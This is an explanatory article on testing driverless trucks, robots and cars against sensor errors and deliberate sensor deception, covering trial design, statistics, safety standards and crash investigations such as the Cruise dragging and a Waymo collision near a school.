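Driverless trucks in factories often rely on a safety laser scanner, which stops the truck when anything enters a protected zone. The scanner doesn't have to recognise people, so its test objects can be simple. ISO 3691-4, the safety standard for such trucks, uses two cylinders. One is 70 millimetres across and 400 millimetres tall and represents a lower leg. The other is 200 millimetres across and 600 millimetres long, and is laid across the path to represent a person lying on the floor.

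These sizes set requirements for the scanner. A horizontal beam more than 20 centimetres above the floor passes over the lying cylinder. The gap between neighbouring measurements must also be small enough to hit the cylinder that represents a leg. At a spacing of 0.5°, the gap is 3.5 centimetres at a distance of 4 metres, so about two measurements hit that cylinder. At 8 metres, the gap is 7 centimetres and only one does. Test pieces for these scanners are also very dark, because black trousers reflect little light.

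Stopping the robot for any object the scanner detects avoids much of the trouble with dummies. A printed shirt that makes its wearer look like a bush can't defeat this system, because the robot would stop for a bush too. The drawback is that it also stops for every stray carton.

The cylinders don't represent the parts of a person that are off the floor. A worker who leans out from a shelf or reaches down from a ladder may have their head or arm in the truck's path but no part of their body at the height of the scanner's beam. A load that sticks out beyond the truck can strike someone whose legs are outside the protected zone. Developers who replace the scanner with a camera that recognises people can't use the cylinders to show that it works, since a camera that ignored a black cylinder would be working correctly. They need tests with realistic figures that crouch, carry boxes and appear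 from behind racks.

### Staged disasters for rescue robots

The Subterranean Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, was the largest public test of robots searching underground. Teams sent robots through tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves to find hidden targets. These included heated mannequins representing survivors, phones transmitting radio signals, rooms with raised carbon dioxide levels, and ordinary items such as backpacks. A team scored a point for correctly identifying a target's type and reporting its position to within 5 metres. Each team could submit only a limited number of reports, which discouraged guessing.

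In the September 2021 final, the robots had an hour to find 40 objects. CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 each found 23, and CERBERUS won on a tie-break. These scores count backpacks and tools as well as survivor mannequins, so 23 out of 40 isn't a detection rate for people. The scores also depend on how much of the course the robots reached, how accurately they tracked their own position and whether their radio links held. A robot could detect a mannequin and still get no point because its estimate of its own position was off by 6 metres.

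The heated mannequins were a fairer test of thermal cameras than unheated ones, but the teams knew in advance what kinds of objects to look for and could train detectors on them. A real survivor might be covered in grey dust, with only a hand visible. The planted phones tested only whether a robot could locate a transmitter.

DARPA's later Triage Challenge moved from finding casualties to assessing them. Its robots report the injuries and vital signs of both actors and mannequins. An actor has a real pulse and real breathing but can't safely stop either, so only a mannequin can represent a casualty who isn't breathing. If the mannequins are also cooler or stiffer than the actors, a robot could learn to recognise mannequins instead of the absence of breathing. Organisers can prevent this by including some mannequins that simulate breathing.

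### A painted wall on video

In March 2025 the engineer Mark Rober published the video *Can You Fool A Self Driving Car?* He compared a Tesla Model Y, which relies on cameras, with a Lexus fitted with a Luminar LiDAR. The Tesla stopped for a child-sized mannequin in clear conditions but hit it in artificial fog and in heavy spray. It also drove at about 40 mph (64 km/h) through a wall painted to look like the road behind it. The Lexus stopped for the wall.

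The Tesla was using Autopilot, which steers and keeps its distance while a driver supervises, rather than the company's more advanced Full Self-Driving software. Viewers noticed that Autopilot appeared to switch off just before the impact. This matters little for judging detection, because a car at this speed needs about 36 metres to stop and should have reacted two seconds before reaching the wall.

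Rober used the same obstacles for both cars, but the cars differed in software and brakes as well as sensors. The Lexus was a demonstration vehicle for the LiDAR. So few runs can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. The wall test also included no person, and drivers don't meet such walls on the road. The mannequin in fog and spray is more relevant to pedestrians, though a single artificial cloud is a poor test of how either sensor performs in real weather.

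Another video maker, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the wall test with Full Self-Driving. A Model Y with an older computer did not stop, but a Cybertruck with newer hardware and software did. Both relied on cameras, so Rober's result applies to the version of Autopilot he drove and doesn't establish that a car needs LiDAR to detect a painted wall.

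## Testing resistance to deception

Someone who has to approve a machine needs to know how often a deception works, under which conditions, and whether the machine then does anything dangerous. Finding this out takes a planned series of trials rather than a few runs on video. The owners of the machine and the site must give written permission for the trials.

A warehouse robot, for example, might drive at up to 1.5 m/s and use a colour camera and a thermal camera to recognise people and slow down near them. A separate safety laser scanner stops it if anything comes very close. Its engineers might worry about portable heaters, because one very hot object in view can reduce the contrast of everything else in a thermal image.

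### From a claim to a set of trials

The team starts by writing down a claim that a trial could contradict. For example, in at least 95% of encounters with a heater in view, the robot slows to 0.3 m/s before it comes within 2 metres of a worker standing in its aisle. A claim such as "the robot resists thermal attacks" is too vague.

Next, the team lists the signals that the claim depends on, which here are the thermal image, the colour image, the estimated distance to the worker and the robot's own speed. The list helps to expose tests that are too easy. If all the trials take place under bright lights, the colour camera may find the worker every time, and the heater's effect on the thermal camera will then never change the result. Some trials therefore need to take place in a dark aisle.

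The team then decides what the attacker knows and can do. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) examines whether published attacks rest on realistic assumptions, and the team can ask the same about its own test. A visitor could leave a heater in an aisle but probably couldn't change the robot's software. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) attacked small robot cars and assumed that the attacker had already broken into the vehicle, so most of their results are of little use for judging what a visitor could do. The exception is a test that used a projector to cast false lane lines onto the floor, which required no access to the software.

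The trials should come in matched pairs. Both runs in a pair use the same dummy, aisle, speed and lighting, but the heater is hot in one and cold in the other. The cold heater stays in place because its casing might block the camera's view, and any blocking should affect both runs equally. A coin toss decides which run comes first, because if all the hot runs took place in the afternoon, the warmth of the building could cause misses that the team would blame on the heater.

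The runs with a cold heater also show how often the machine fails without any deception. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) analysed simulated crashes of two driving systems that learn to plan a route directly from sensor data. It counted another road user as detected if the software found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. By that measure, the systems had detected the other road user in about 96% of the crashes but then responded badly. Without matched runs, a tester could mistake such planning failures for the effect of an attack.

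The team then repeats the trials with the defence switched on, and again with a tester who knows how the defence works. The last round usually matters most. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) describes simple LiDAR filters that remove isolated points or loose clusters. These filters reduce naive attacks, but an attacker who knows about them can arrange false points to resemble a real object or stay consistent over time.

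Another useful test shows what happens when the defence fails completely. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examines whether a vehicle's controller can keep it safe when perception supplies false input. For the warehouse robot, the team could feed the planner an empty scene and check that the laser scanner still stops the robot in front of a dummy.

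### Simulation, recordings, bench and track

Each type of test answers a different part of the question.

| Type of test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How tracking, planning and braking respond to given detection errors | Whether a real sensor produces those errors |
| Replayed recordings | Whether a detector accepts altered data in real scenes | What the machine would do next |
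| Bench | What the real sensor outputs with the deception in front of it | The effects of driving, distance and weather |
| Closed track | How the whole machine behaves in the conditions tested | Rare failures and untested conditions |

*ATLAS* (2026) inserts recorded LiDAR traces of vehicles into Waymo's street data, 15 to 20 metres ahead of the car. The software calculates which laser beams would hit the inserted vehicle and which other objects would block them, so the sensor could plausibly have produced the altered scan.

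Test results also depend on how researchers alter a recording. Khan and Hasan report an 83% success rate for phantom pedestrians, but they assumed that the physical attack had already produced the intended data, because they considered the infrared laser and the electromagnetic interference too complex to model. A bench test with a real sensor could check whether the attack produces that data.

Bench tests should also run long enough for slow effects to develop. Khan and colleagues criticise research on perception attacks for its short evaluations. A thermal after-image builds up over several corrections, so a ten-second test could miss it.

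On a track, testers can test the sensor, software and brakes together. Yahia and colleagues first had a safety driver drive the car towards the mirrors while it recorded sensor data, then let the software drive. In each run they logged the car's map of free space, its list of detected objects, and its throttle, brake and steering commands on a common clock. An investigator can use such logs to trace an unnecessary stop back to the first false object.

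Safety precautions limit what a track test can show. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on a private road with exclusive permission, only at night. A licensed driver sat in the car, observers kept people off the road, and anyone who might be exposed to the laser wore goggles. In the tests that removed objects from the LiDAR's view, the car drove at 5 km/h to avoid damaging the facilities. A car at that speed needs less than a metre to stop, so these tests show little about braking at normal speeds.

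A team can make up for some of this by measuring the sensor's errors on a bench or with a parked machine, then using them in a simulation to find the most dangerous speeds and distances. It can then save its limited track time for those cases. Every test should use the same version of the software. Zhang and colleagues point out that Baidu's Apollo may not predict the movement of an object that is hardly moving. An attack that relies on a false prediction for a parked car can therefore succeed in a research system assembled from separate parts and fail in Apollo.

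### Frames, tracks and actions

A tester can count errors in single frames, in tracked objects or in the machine's actions. Single-frame errors are the easiest to measure because one drive produces hundreds of images. Tracking measures show whether the machine kept track of the person throughout the encounter, and action measures show whether it slowed, stopped or hit something. A safety claim should rest on the machine's actions, which the other two measures help explain.

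Memory in the software can make results differ greatly between these levels. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial systems commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. To hide the sign, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. An attack with a 90% chance of success at each of ten independent moments would hide the sign only about 35% of the time.

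The same memory helps an attacker who wants to create a phantom, because one false detection may be enough. If an attack has an independent 10% chance of causing a false detection in each of ten frames, the chance of at least one is $1-(1-0.1)^{10}$, or 65%. A low success rate per frame is therefore reassuring for hiding attacks but not for phantoms.

Averaging the miss rate across frames can also hide a dangerous change. Wang and colleagues, whose altered stop signs caused many missed frames but no violations, redesigned their attacks to focus on the distances at which the car must decide whether to brake. For the patterned T-shirt and the YOLOv5 detector, a simple average of the miss rate over nine distance bands rose only from 53% to 56%. But at 10 to 15 metres, a range that mattered for braking, the miss rate rose from 17% to 62%. Collisions per ten simulated runs rose from none to seven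 at 25 mph, from one to eight at 30 mph and from six to nine at 35 mph.

Test results also depend on settings outside the detector. With one altered stop sign, a car travelling at 35 mph and braking gently at 3.4 m/s² crossed the stop line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's. With Apollo's settings and braking of 6 m/s², it always stopped in time. A published success rate therefore applies only to the combination of detector, tracker and braking that was tested.

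Tracking doesn't always reduce the effect of an attack. In a demonstration on recorded street data, Zhang and colleagues changed the label of a nearby vehicle from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's track and started a new one for the motorcycle, and the new track had too little history for the software to predict the vehicle's movement. The detector found a vehicle in the right place throughout, so a test that counted only missed objects would have recorded no error.

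*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) provides a useful set of action measures for cars. It ran 155 simulated routes three times each and counted how often the car failed to brake when it needed to, how often it braked hard without need, and how many runs ended in a preventable collision. A side or rear impact doesn't count as preventable, and neither does a collision in which the need to brake arose less than

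$$\frac{v}{6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.4\ \text{s}$$

before contact. At 50 km/h this is 2.7 seconds. Braking could not have prevented most of the collisions on these routes, so the total number of crashes would have been a poor measure of the detector. The paper itself cautions that the experiment measures braking behaviour and not driving safety.

A tester also has to confirm that the deception took place. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026), which deals with false messages between vehicles, matches each altered message to a record of its arrival and then to any speed command it caused. It also compares the number of collisions with the number in a run without the attack. In the warehouse, the thermal camera's raw values can confirm that the heater was hot and in view. Without this check, a heater that had switched itself off would look like a successful defence.

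Nguyen and colleagues measured processing time and frame rate as well as steering. Each run lasted 13 seconds, and the attack started after five. Attacks that delayed or dropped data reduced the frame rate but hardly changed the steering. On a straight track, a robot that reacts too slowly may still appear to drive well, so tests should also record timing.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the robot passes every one of $n$ independent trials. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

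$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Wang and colleagues' original shirt caused no collisions in ten runs at 25 mph. On its own, that result is compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%.

The claim of at least 95% therefore needs 59 encounters without a failure. This test is demanding because a robot that fails in only 1% of encounters still has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59. The team could instead plan 93 encounters and allow one failure, which gives the same limit. It has to choose between the two plans before the trials begin, because the limits in the table no longer hold if it keeps adding runs until the result looks good.

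The trials must also be independent. If each approach lasts five seconds and the camera takes 20 images a second, 59 approaches produce 5,900 images but still count as only 59 trials. Even separate approaches may resemble one another if they share a dummy and an afternoon. When a team makes $m$ runs per session and results within a session have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of trials is roughly

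$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If runs in the same session have a correlation of 0.2, sixty runs in six sessions of ten give about as much information as 21 independent runs. This raises the upper limit from 5% to 13%. Adding sessions with different clothing, dummies and temperatures would help more than adding runs on the same day.

All of this assumes that future encounters resemble the tested ones. That assumption may be reasonable for heaters that people leave lying around, but not for an attacker, who chooses the encounter. Suppose a heater could stand in 200 places and hides a worker from only one of them. If the team picks a place at random for each of 59 trials, it has a 74% chance of never trying the dangerous one, in which case it would report a failure rate below 5%. An attacker who finds that place can use it every time and cause a failure in every encounter.

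Running more random trials is an inefficient way to find the worst case. The team should give an informed tester a fixed amount of time to search for it, and then measure the failure rate in that case with new trials. The trials from the search don't count toward this rate, because the tester chose that case for its bad results. The report should state how long the search took and what the tester knew. The result covers only the worst case that this tester found, and a more skilled attacker might find a worse one.

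### Accidents and attacks in the standards

For cars, ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards from a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. One example is a thermal camera that can't distinguish a person from a hot background even though no part has broken. Under the standard's 2019 forerunner, engineers had to identify "triggering events" such as bad weather or poor reflections. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), these events can also serve as test scenarios.

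The current edition of ISO's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* was published in 2022, and ISO lists it as due for revision (stage 90.92). The standard covers foreseeable misuse, but not cybersecurity threats or deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

Attacks fall under ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. It covers parts inside the vehicle or on its perimeter, according to Cybellum's *ISO SAE 21434 FAQ*. UN Regulation 155 makes such risk management a legal condition for vehicle approval and requires manufacturers to test their security measures. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024.

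The EU Machinery Regulation is the relevant law for warehouse robots because they aren't road vehicles. It is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its safety requirements cover the effects of accidents and foreseeable malicious acts on a machine's control system.

If a builder leaves a heat lamp beside a road and it makes a car's thermal camera lose sight of a pedestrian, that is a triggering event under ISO 21448. Placing the same lamp there to hide the pedestrian fits ISO/SAE 21434's definition of an attack path as a "set of deliberate actions".

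| Rules | Lamp left by accident | Lamp placed on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | In scope | Out of scope as a cybersecurity threat |
| ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 | Out of scope | In scope if the analysts treat it as an attack on the camera |
| EU Machinery Regulation | In scope for machines | In scope for machines if the act is foreseeable |

The safety and security teams could easily each leave the second case to the other. The safety team's standard excludes attacks, and the security team can argue that nobody has touched the car's electronics or data. But the camera receives the same radiation in both cases, and the pedestrian is in the same danger.

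*Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) proposes avoiding this problem by assessing sensor attacks through the cycle engineers already use for SOTIF, which is to identify a hazard, change the design and check again. It notes that ISO/SAE 21434, then still a draft, leaves specific attacks out of scope. One set of trials can therefore serve both the safety and security analyses, but each analysis needs its own estimate of likelihood. For the accident, the team estimates how often hot lamps appear in view, and for the attack, how easily somebody could find and use the worst position.

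None of these rules sets a pass mark for a test like the one with the heater. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) finds that ISO 21448 suggests dividing a risk target for the whole vehicle into requirements for its parts, but is vague about how. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) cites the view that existing safety standards don't sufficiently address problems specific to AI. The team has to justify its 95% itself, based on the number of encounters it expects and the harm a failure could cause.

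### A test plan for the warehouse robot

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | With a heater in view, the robot slows to 0.3 m/s before it comes within 2 metres of a worker standing in its aisle, in at least 95% of encounters |
| Permission and safety | The site owner and the robot's manufacturer agree in writing. The team closes the aisle, uses a heated dummy instead of a person, keeps the laser scanner on, and gives one person an emergency stop and a fire extinguisher |
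| Signals | Thermal image, colour image, distance to the worker, robot speed |
| Assumed attacker | A visitor who can leave an ordinary heater in the aisle but can't touch the robot or its software |
| Bench check | The team confirms that the heater changes the thermal image, and measures by how much |
| Round 1, defence off | 20 matched pairs, heater hot and cold |
| Round 2, defence on | 59 matched pairs, spread over at least six days, half of them in a dark aisle |
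| Round 3, informed tester | A tester with the design documents has two days to find the worst position. The team then makes 59 new runs there with the heater hot and the defence on |
| Round 4, empty aisle | 59 runs with the heater hot, the defence on and no dummy |
| Failure | The robot comes within 2 metres of the dummy at more than 0.3 m/s, even if the scanner then stops it |
| Needless slowdown | The robot slows for a person in an empty aisle |
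| Records | Raw images, detections, tracks, speed commands, actual speed, processing time and air temperature, all on one clock |
| Pass | No failures in rounds 2 and 3, and no more than two needless slowdowns in round 4 |
| Validity | This robot model, software version and type of heater. A change to any of them requires new trials |

The plan's 276 runs take about 14 hours at three minutes each, plus the two days of searching. Round 1 comes first because it can save much of that time. If the heater has no effect with the defence off, success in later rounds would not show that the defence works, and the team should look for a harder test before it continues.

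If the robot fails round 2 or 3, it goes back to its engineers. After they change the software, the team repeats the whole round, because a fix for one heater position may cause a failure at another. The informed tester also gets the new design and another two days.

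## Responding when sensors disagree

A machine that passes its tests will still encounter scenes in which one sensor detects a person and another doesn't. It can then continue, slow down, stop, look again from a different position, or ask a human. A parked robot has time to decide, but a moving car keeps going while it waits, which leaves it less distance to brake.

### How likely a person has to be

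Let $p$ be the probability that somebody is in the way, $C_{miss}$ the cost of driving on when somebody is there, and $C_{false}$ the cost of stopping when nobody is. Driving on has an expected cost of $p\,C_{miss}$ and stopping one of $(1-p)\,C_{false}$. Stopping is therefore better when

$$p > \frac{C_{false}}{C_{false}+C_{miss}}.$$

If missing a person is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the machine should stop whenever the probability that someone is there exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A threshold of 50% would imply that hitting someone is no worse than stopping for nothing.

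A detector's confidence score isn't a probability, so engineers have to estimate the chance that a detection is a person by counting how often detections with a given score, in given conditions, turned out to be people. Showing with 95% confidence that this share is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent detections, none of which turned out to be a person.

The same reasoning applies to places the sensors can't see. If there is a 0.5% chance that a child will step out from any given gap between parked cars outside a school, the car should slow down even though its sensors detect nobody.

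The harm also depends on how the car responds and what is around it. Suppose hitting a pedestrian counts as 1,000 units of harm, slowing gently counts as 1, and braking hard with another car close behind counts as 50 because of the risk of a rear-end collision. The threshold is still about 0.1% for slowing gently, but it rises to 4.8% for braking hard. These numbers are invented, and two sensible engineers could easily choose values that differ by a factor of ten.

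### Needless braking and its abuse

Needless braking injures people. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that hard braking by Zoox's automated cars contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries, in a fleet of 258 vehicles. Each collision involved a vulnerable road user. According to NHTSA's recall notice, a motorcyclist rapidly approaching from behind or a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk, for example, could trigger the braking. In such cases the software detects a real road user but wrongly predicts a collision, so a better detector would not help.

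Milder braking seems to have done less harm. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 Teslas and about 25,900 reports of "phantom braking". The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often on a sunny road with shadows. NHTSA identified no collisions. If the reports were complete and independent, the collision rate would be below about one in 8,600 incidents. But the drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, which nobody can do in an empty robotaxi. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 because the hazard was low, but said it was not ruling out a defect.

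A low threshold also lets anyone stop a car by leaving a mannequin in a narrow street. A person can already do this by standing in the road, but a mannequin can stay there all night, and a prankster can set out several.

Raising the threshold wherever phantoms keep appearing would be a mistake, because somebody could stage phantoms at one spot for a week and make every car in the fleet less likely to react to a real person there. It's safer for the first car to stop, scan again from a slightly different position, and pass at walking pace if there is room. The operator can meanwhile route other cars around the street.

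Stopping is not always safe either, for example on a railway crossing or across the exit of a fire station. Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, clusters of Waymo cars stood motionless at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. When an ordinary event like this affects many cars at once, a cautious response by each car can become a problem for the city.

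### Thirty metres at 40 km/h

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h when its LiDAR reports a person 30 metres ahead and its thermal camera reports nobody. With the rates from the earlier fusion example, the probability that a person is there is about 4.6%. On a warm evening when the thermal camera misses 60% of people, the probability rises to 37%.

Both figures are far above 0.1%, so the car shouldn't continue at full speed. But 4.6% is just under the 4.8% threshold for braking hard with another car close behind, so whether to brake hard in that case depends on the values invented for how bad each outcome is.

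The car reacts in half a second and can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs about 16 metres to stop. If it has to stop at least 2 metres short of the person, it has 28 metres. It can first slow gently at $a_1$ = 2 m/s² for a time $T$ and then brake hard at $a_2$ = 6 m/s², provided that

$$v t_r + \left(vT - \tfrac{1}{2}a_1T^2\right) + \frac{(v-a_1T)^2}{2a_2} \le 28\ \text{m},$$

where $v$ is the initial speed and $t_r$ the reaction time. The longest possible $T$ is 2.0 seconds.

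| Response | Latest time to order hard braking | Speed when hard braking begins |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard at once | Immediately | 40 km/h |
| Keep the speed and wait | After 1.1 seconds | 40 km/h |
| Slow gently and wait | After 2.0 seconds | 26 km/h |

Slowing gently gives the car nearly twice as long to gather evidence. At ten scans a second, the LiDAR completes about 20 scans before the deadline instead of 11. By then the car is 10 metres from the reported person, who would appear three times as tall in the thermal image as at 30 metres.

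Two LiDAR scans without the figure would lower the probability from 4.6% to about 0.01% if their errors were independent. But successive scans are too similar for their errors to be independent, so the software should require that the figure be absent from scans taken at several distances. It should also look for a cause of the disagreement, such as a hot object that has reduced the contrast of the thermal image.

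Slowing gently first also warns the driver behind. If the car brakes hard at once, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard needs a gap of about 17 metres. If the car slows gently for two seconds first, the same driver needs 4.5 metres. The 4.5-metre figure assumes he brakes hard as soon as he reacts to the brake lights, which is optimistic.

A simpler option at this distance is to brake at a steady 2.8 m/s² from the start. This would stop the car 2 metres short of the person without hard braking, and the car could release the brakes once the sensors showed that the path was clear. If the LiDAR first reported the person at 20 metres, the car would have only 0.2 seconds to spare, so it should brake hard immediately.

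### The woman under the Cruise car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crossing and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her about 6 metres. Cruise (2024) commissioned and published the most detailed account, a partly redacted analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

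Detection worked at first. The Cruise car detected the woman 38 seconds before hitting her and classified her correctly. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise software's predictions for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision between them, but the planner checked only whether either would cross the Cruise car's path.

The Cruise car's classification and tracking of the pedestrian became intermittent after the Nissan hit her. She landed in the Cruise car's lane about 6.5 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before contact. Half a second later, the car issued a braking command for an unidentified object in the road, and it hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). Braking for an unidentified object was the right response to weak evidence, but the command came too late to prevent the collision.

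Exponent calculates that a brake command at the moment she landed would have avoided contact. Yet its summary suggests that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the car could have begun reacting to that impact two seconds before she landed. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) also concludes that the car had time to avoid her.

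The dragging had other causes. Just before contact, the car's body hid most of the woman from the LiDARs, leaving only a raised leg in view. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over in the outermost lane after a side impact and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so it moved off again 0.05 seconds after stopping.

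One camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The car made its final stop only because she was obstructing a wheel and the software detected that the wheels were turning at different speeds.

Exponent rules out the classifier as a cause of the dragging. After a collision, the software treats any object that isn't a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. The software had the wrong location and chose the wrong response. Exponent also found no hardware failure or software fault, so the system was apparently working as designed.

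Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every nearby person is clear, including anyone underneath. He also wants it to wait for a human's approval. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. When a tracked person disappears close to the car, the software should assume the person is still there until a sensor with a view of the spot shows that it is empty.

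The space under a car needs this check even without a collision. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school" (2026) describes video of a cat that sat under a Waymo car for several seconds before the car pulled away and killed it.

A human asked for help can also be wrong. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's flashing red lights and extended stop arms (Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the federal findings). Nobody was hurt. The car's first response was the safe one, so a single human answer should not be enough to cancel a stop that the car's sensors still support.

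### A child hidden by a parked SUV

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a girl near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. She had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board, investigating separately, found that she had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it.

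In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), Waymo says its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to under 10 km/h) before contact. If this is right, detection and classification worked, and the main problem was occlusion, which would have prevented any sensor on the car from detecting her much earlier.

Waymo adds that, according to its own peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. That presumably means a driver with the same initial speed, but a careful driver might have gone more slowly past a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough there, including whether it kept to posted speed limits.

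A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. If the car reacted in half a second and braked at 6 m/s², it travelled about 8 metres between the girl's appearance and the impact, and needed another 0.6 metres to stop. From 16 mph, it would have stopped within the 8 metres. The reported speeds are approximate and the girl was moving too, so this doesn't prove that driving 1 mph slower would have prevented the collision.

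The car's location also suggested that children might be nearby. It had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. A planner could use the location and time of day to raise its estimated probability that a child is behind each parked car.

Waymo handled the aftermath better than Cruise had. According to the NTSB, the car stayed where it had stopped until a remote agent, who had called 911, directed it to the kerb. The board had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary findings in March 2026.

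### Telling a fault from an attack

None of these official or commissioned accounts attributes the failure to deliberate deception of the sensors. But they provide little evidence of how often such deception happens, because US reporting for automated vehicles centres on crashes. The reporting order covered only three of the four Zoox collisions. NHTSA learned of Tesla's phantom braking largely from drivers' complaints, and an empty robotaxi has nobody aboard to file one. If a phantom person stopped an empty robotaxi for ten seconds, the operator might log the event but never report it, and an engineer could reasonably classify it as an ordinary false detection.

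To tell the difference, an investigator needs data from before the software interprets or compresses them:

| Data to keep | What they help distinguish |
|---|---|
| Every LiDAR return with its time, strength and pulse width, and the times of the sensor's own pulses | Real echoes from injected pulses |
| Raw thermal values and the drift corrections | A real object from an after-image |
| Uncompressed camera images and exposure settings | Darkness or glare from a misleading pattern |
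| Radar samples before filtering | A moving body from an imitated one |
| Complete radio messages with signatures, arrival times and signal strength | A lost or late message from a false one |
| Detections, tracks, commands, processing times, and software and map versions | A sensing error from a planning or map error |

These data take up a lot of space. A camera with 2 million pixels, 12 bits per pixel and 20 images a second produces 60 megabytes a second, so thirteen such cameras fill 47 gigabytes a minute. A car can therefore keep just the last minute or two, overwriting older data, and save that recording when something happens. Collisions shouldn't be the only trigger for saving, because a successful deception may cause only hard braking or a brief disagreement between sensors.

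The recording must also continue until the machine has made its final stop. Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. The full 45-second video became available almost five hours later. Police let the company take the car in exchange for a copy of the short video, so at that point only Cruise had access to the full record. Koopman criticises the lack of any described procedure for preserving evidence such as the vehicle's configuration and communication logs. An independent investigator should get a copy of the raw data before anyone edits it.

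Sensor data alone can't establish intent. Raw thermal values may show that a heater stood beside the road, but not why. An investigator has to visit the site quickly, photograph it and ask who put the heater there. If a false signal matches a real one to within the sensor's noise, the investigator also needs a recording from another sensor or a camera on a nearby building.

### From a failure to a recall

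The quickest response is to restrict where or when the machine operates. If a thermal camera misses people on warm evenings, the operator can introduce a lower speed limit the same day for air temperatures above a certain level. Regulators can impose restrictions too. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the crash, and Cruise reported a recall of 950 vehicles on 2 November.

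NHTSA usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, which it can close or upgrade to an engineering analysis. It has upgraded its investigation of how Tesla's Full Self-Driving software performs in reduced visibility, after nine crashes, one of them fatal (NHTSA). Fog, dust or glare can cause this problem without an attacker.

An automated car may be recalled without having to visit a workshop. When Zoox filed a recall in March 2025, it had already updated all the affected cars by November 2024. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

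Each failure should also become a permanent test. For the Cruise crash, engineers could replay the recorded data to check that the new software keeps the car still after the impact. They should then vary the case, because a fix might work only for the raised leg in that recording. On a closed track, they could place a dummy under the front, side or rear of a stationary car, hide it from some of the sensors, and introduce an error into the map. The car passes if it stays still every time, and it has to pass again after each software update.
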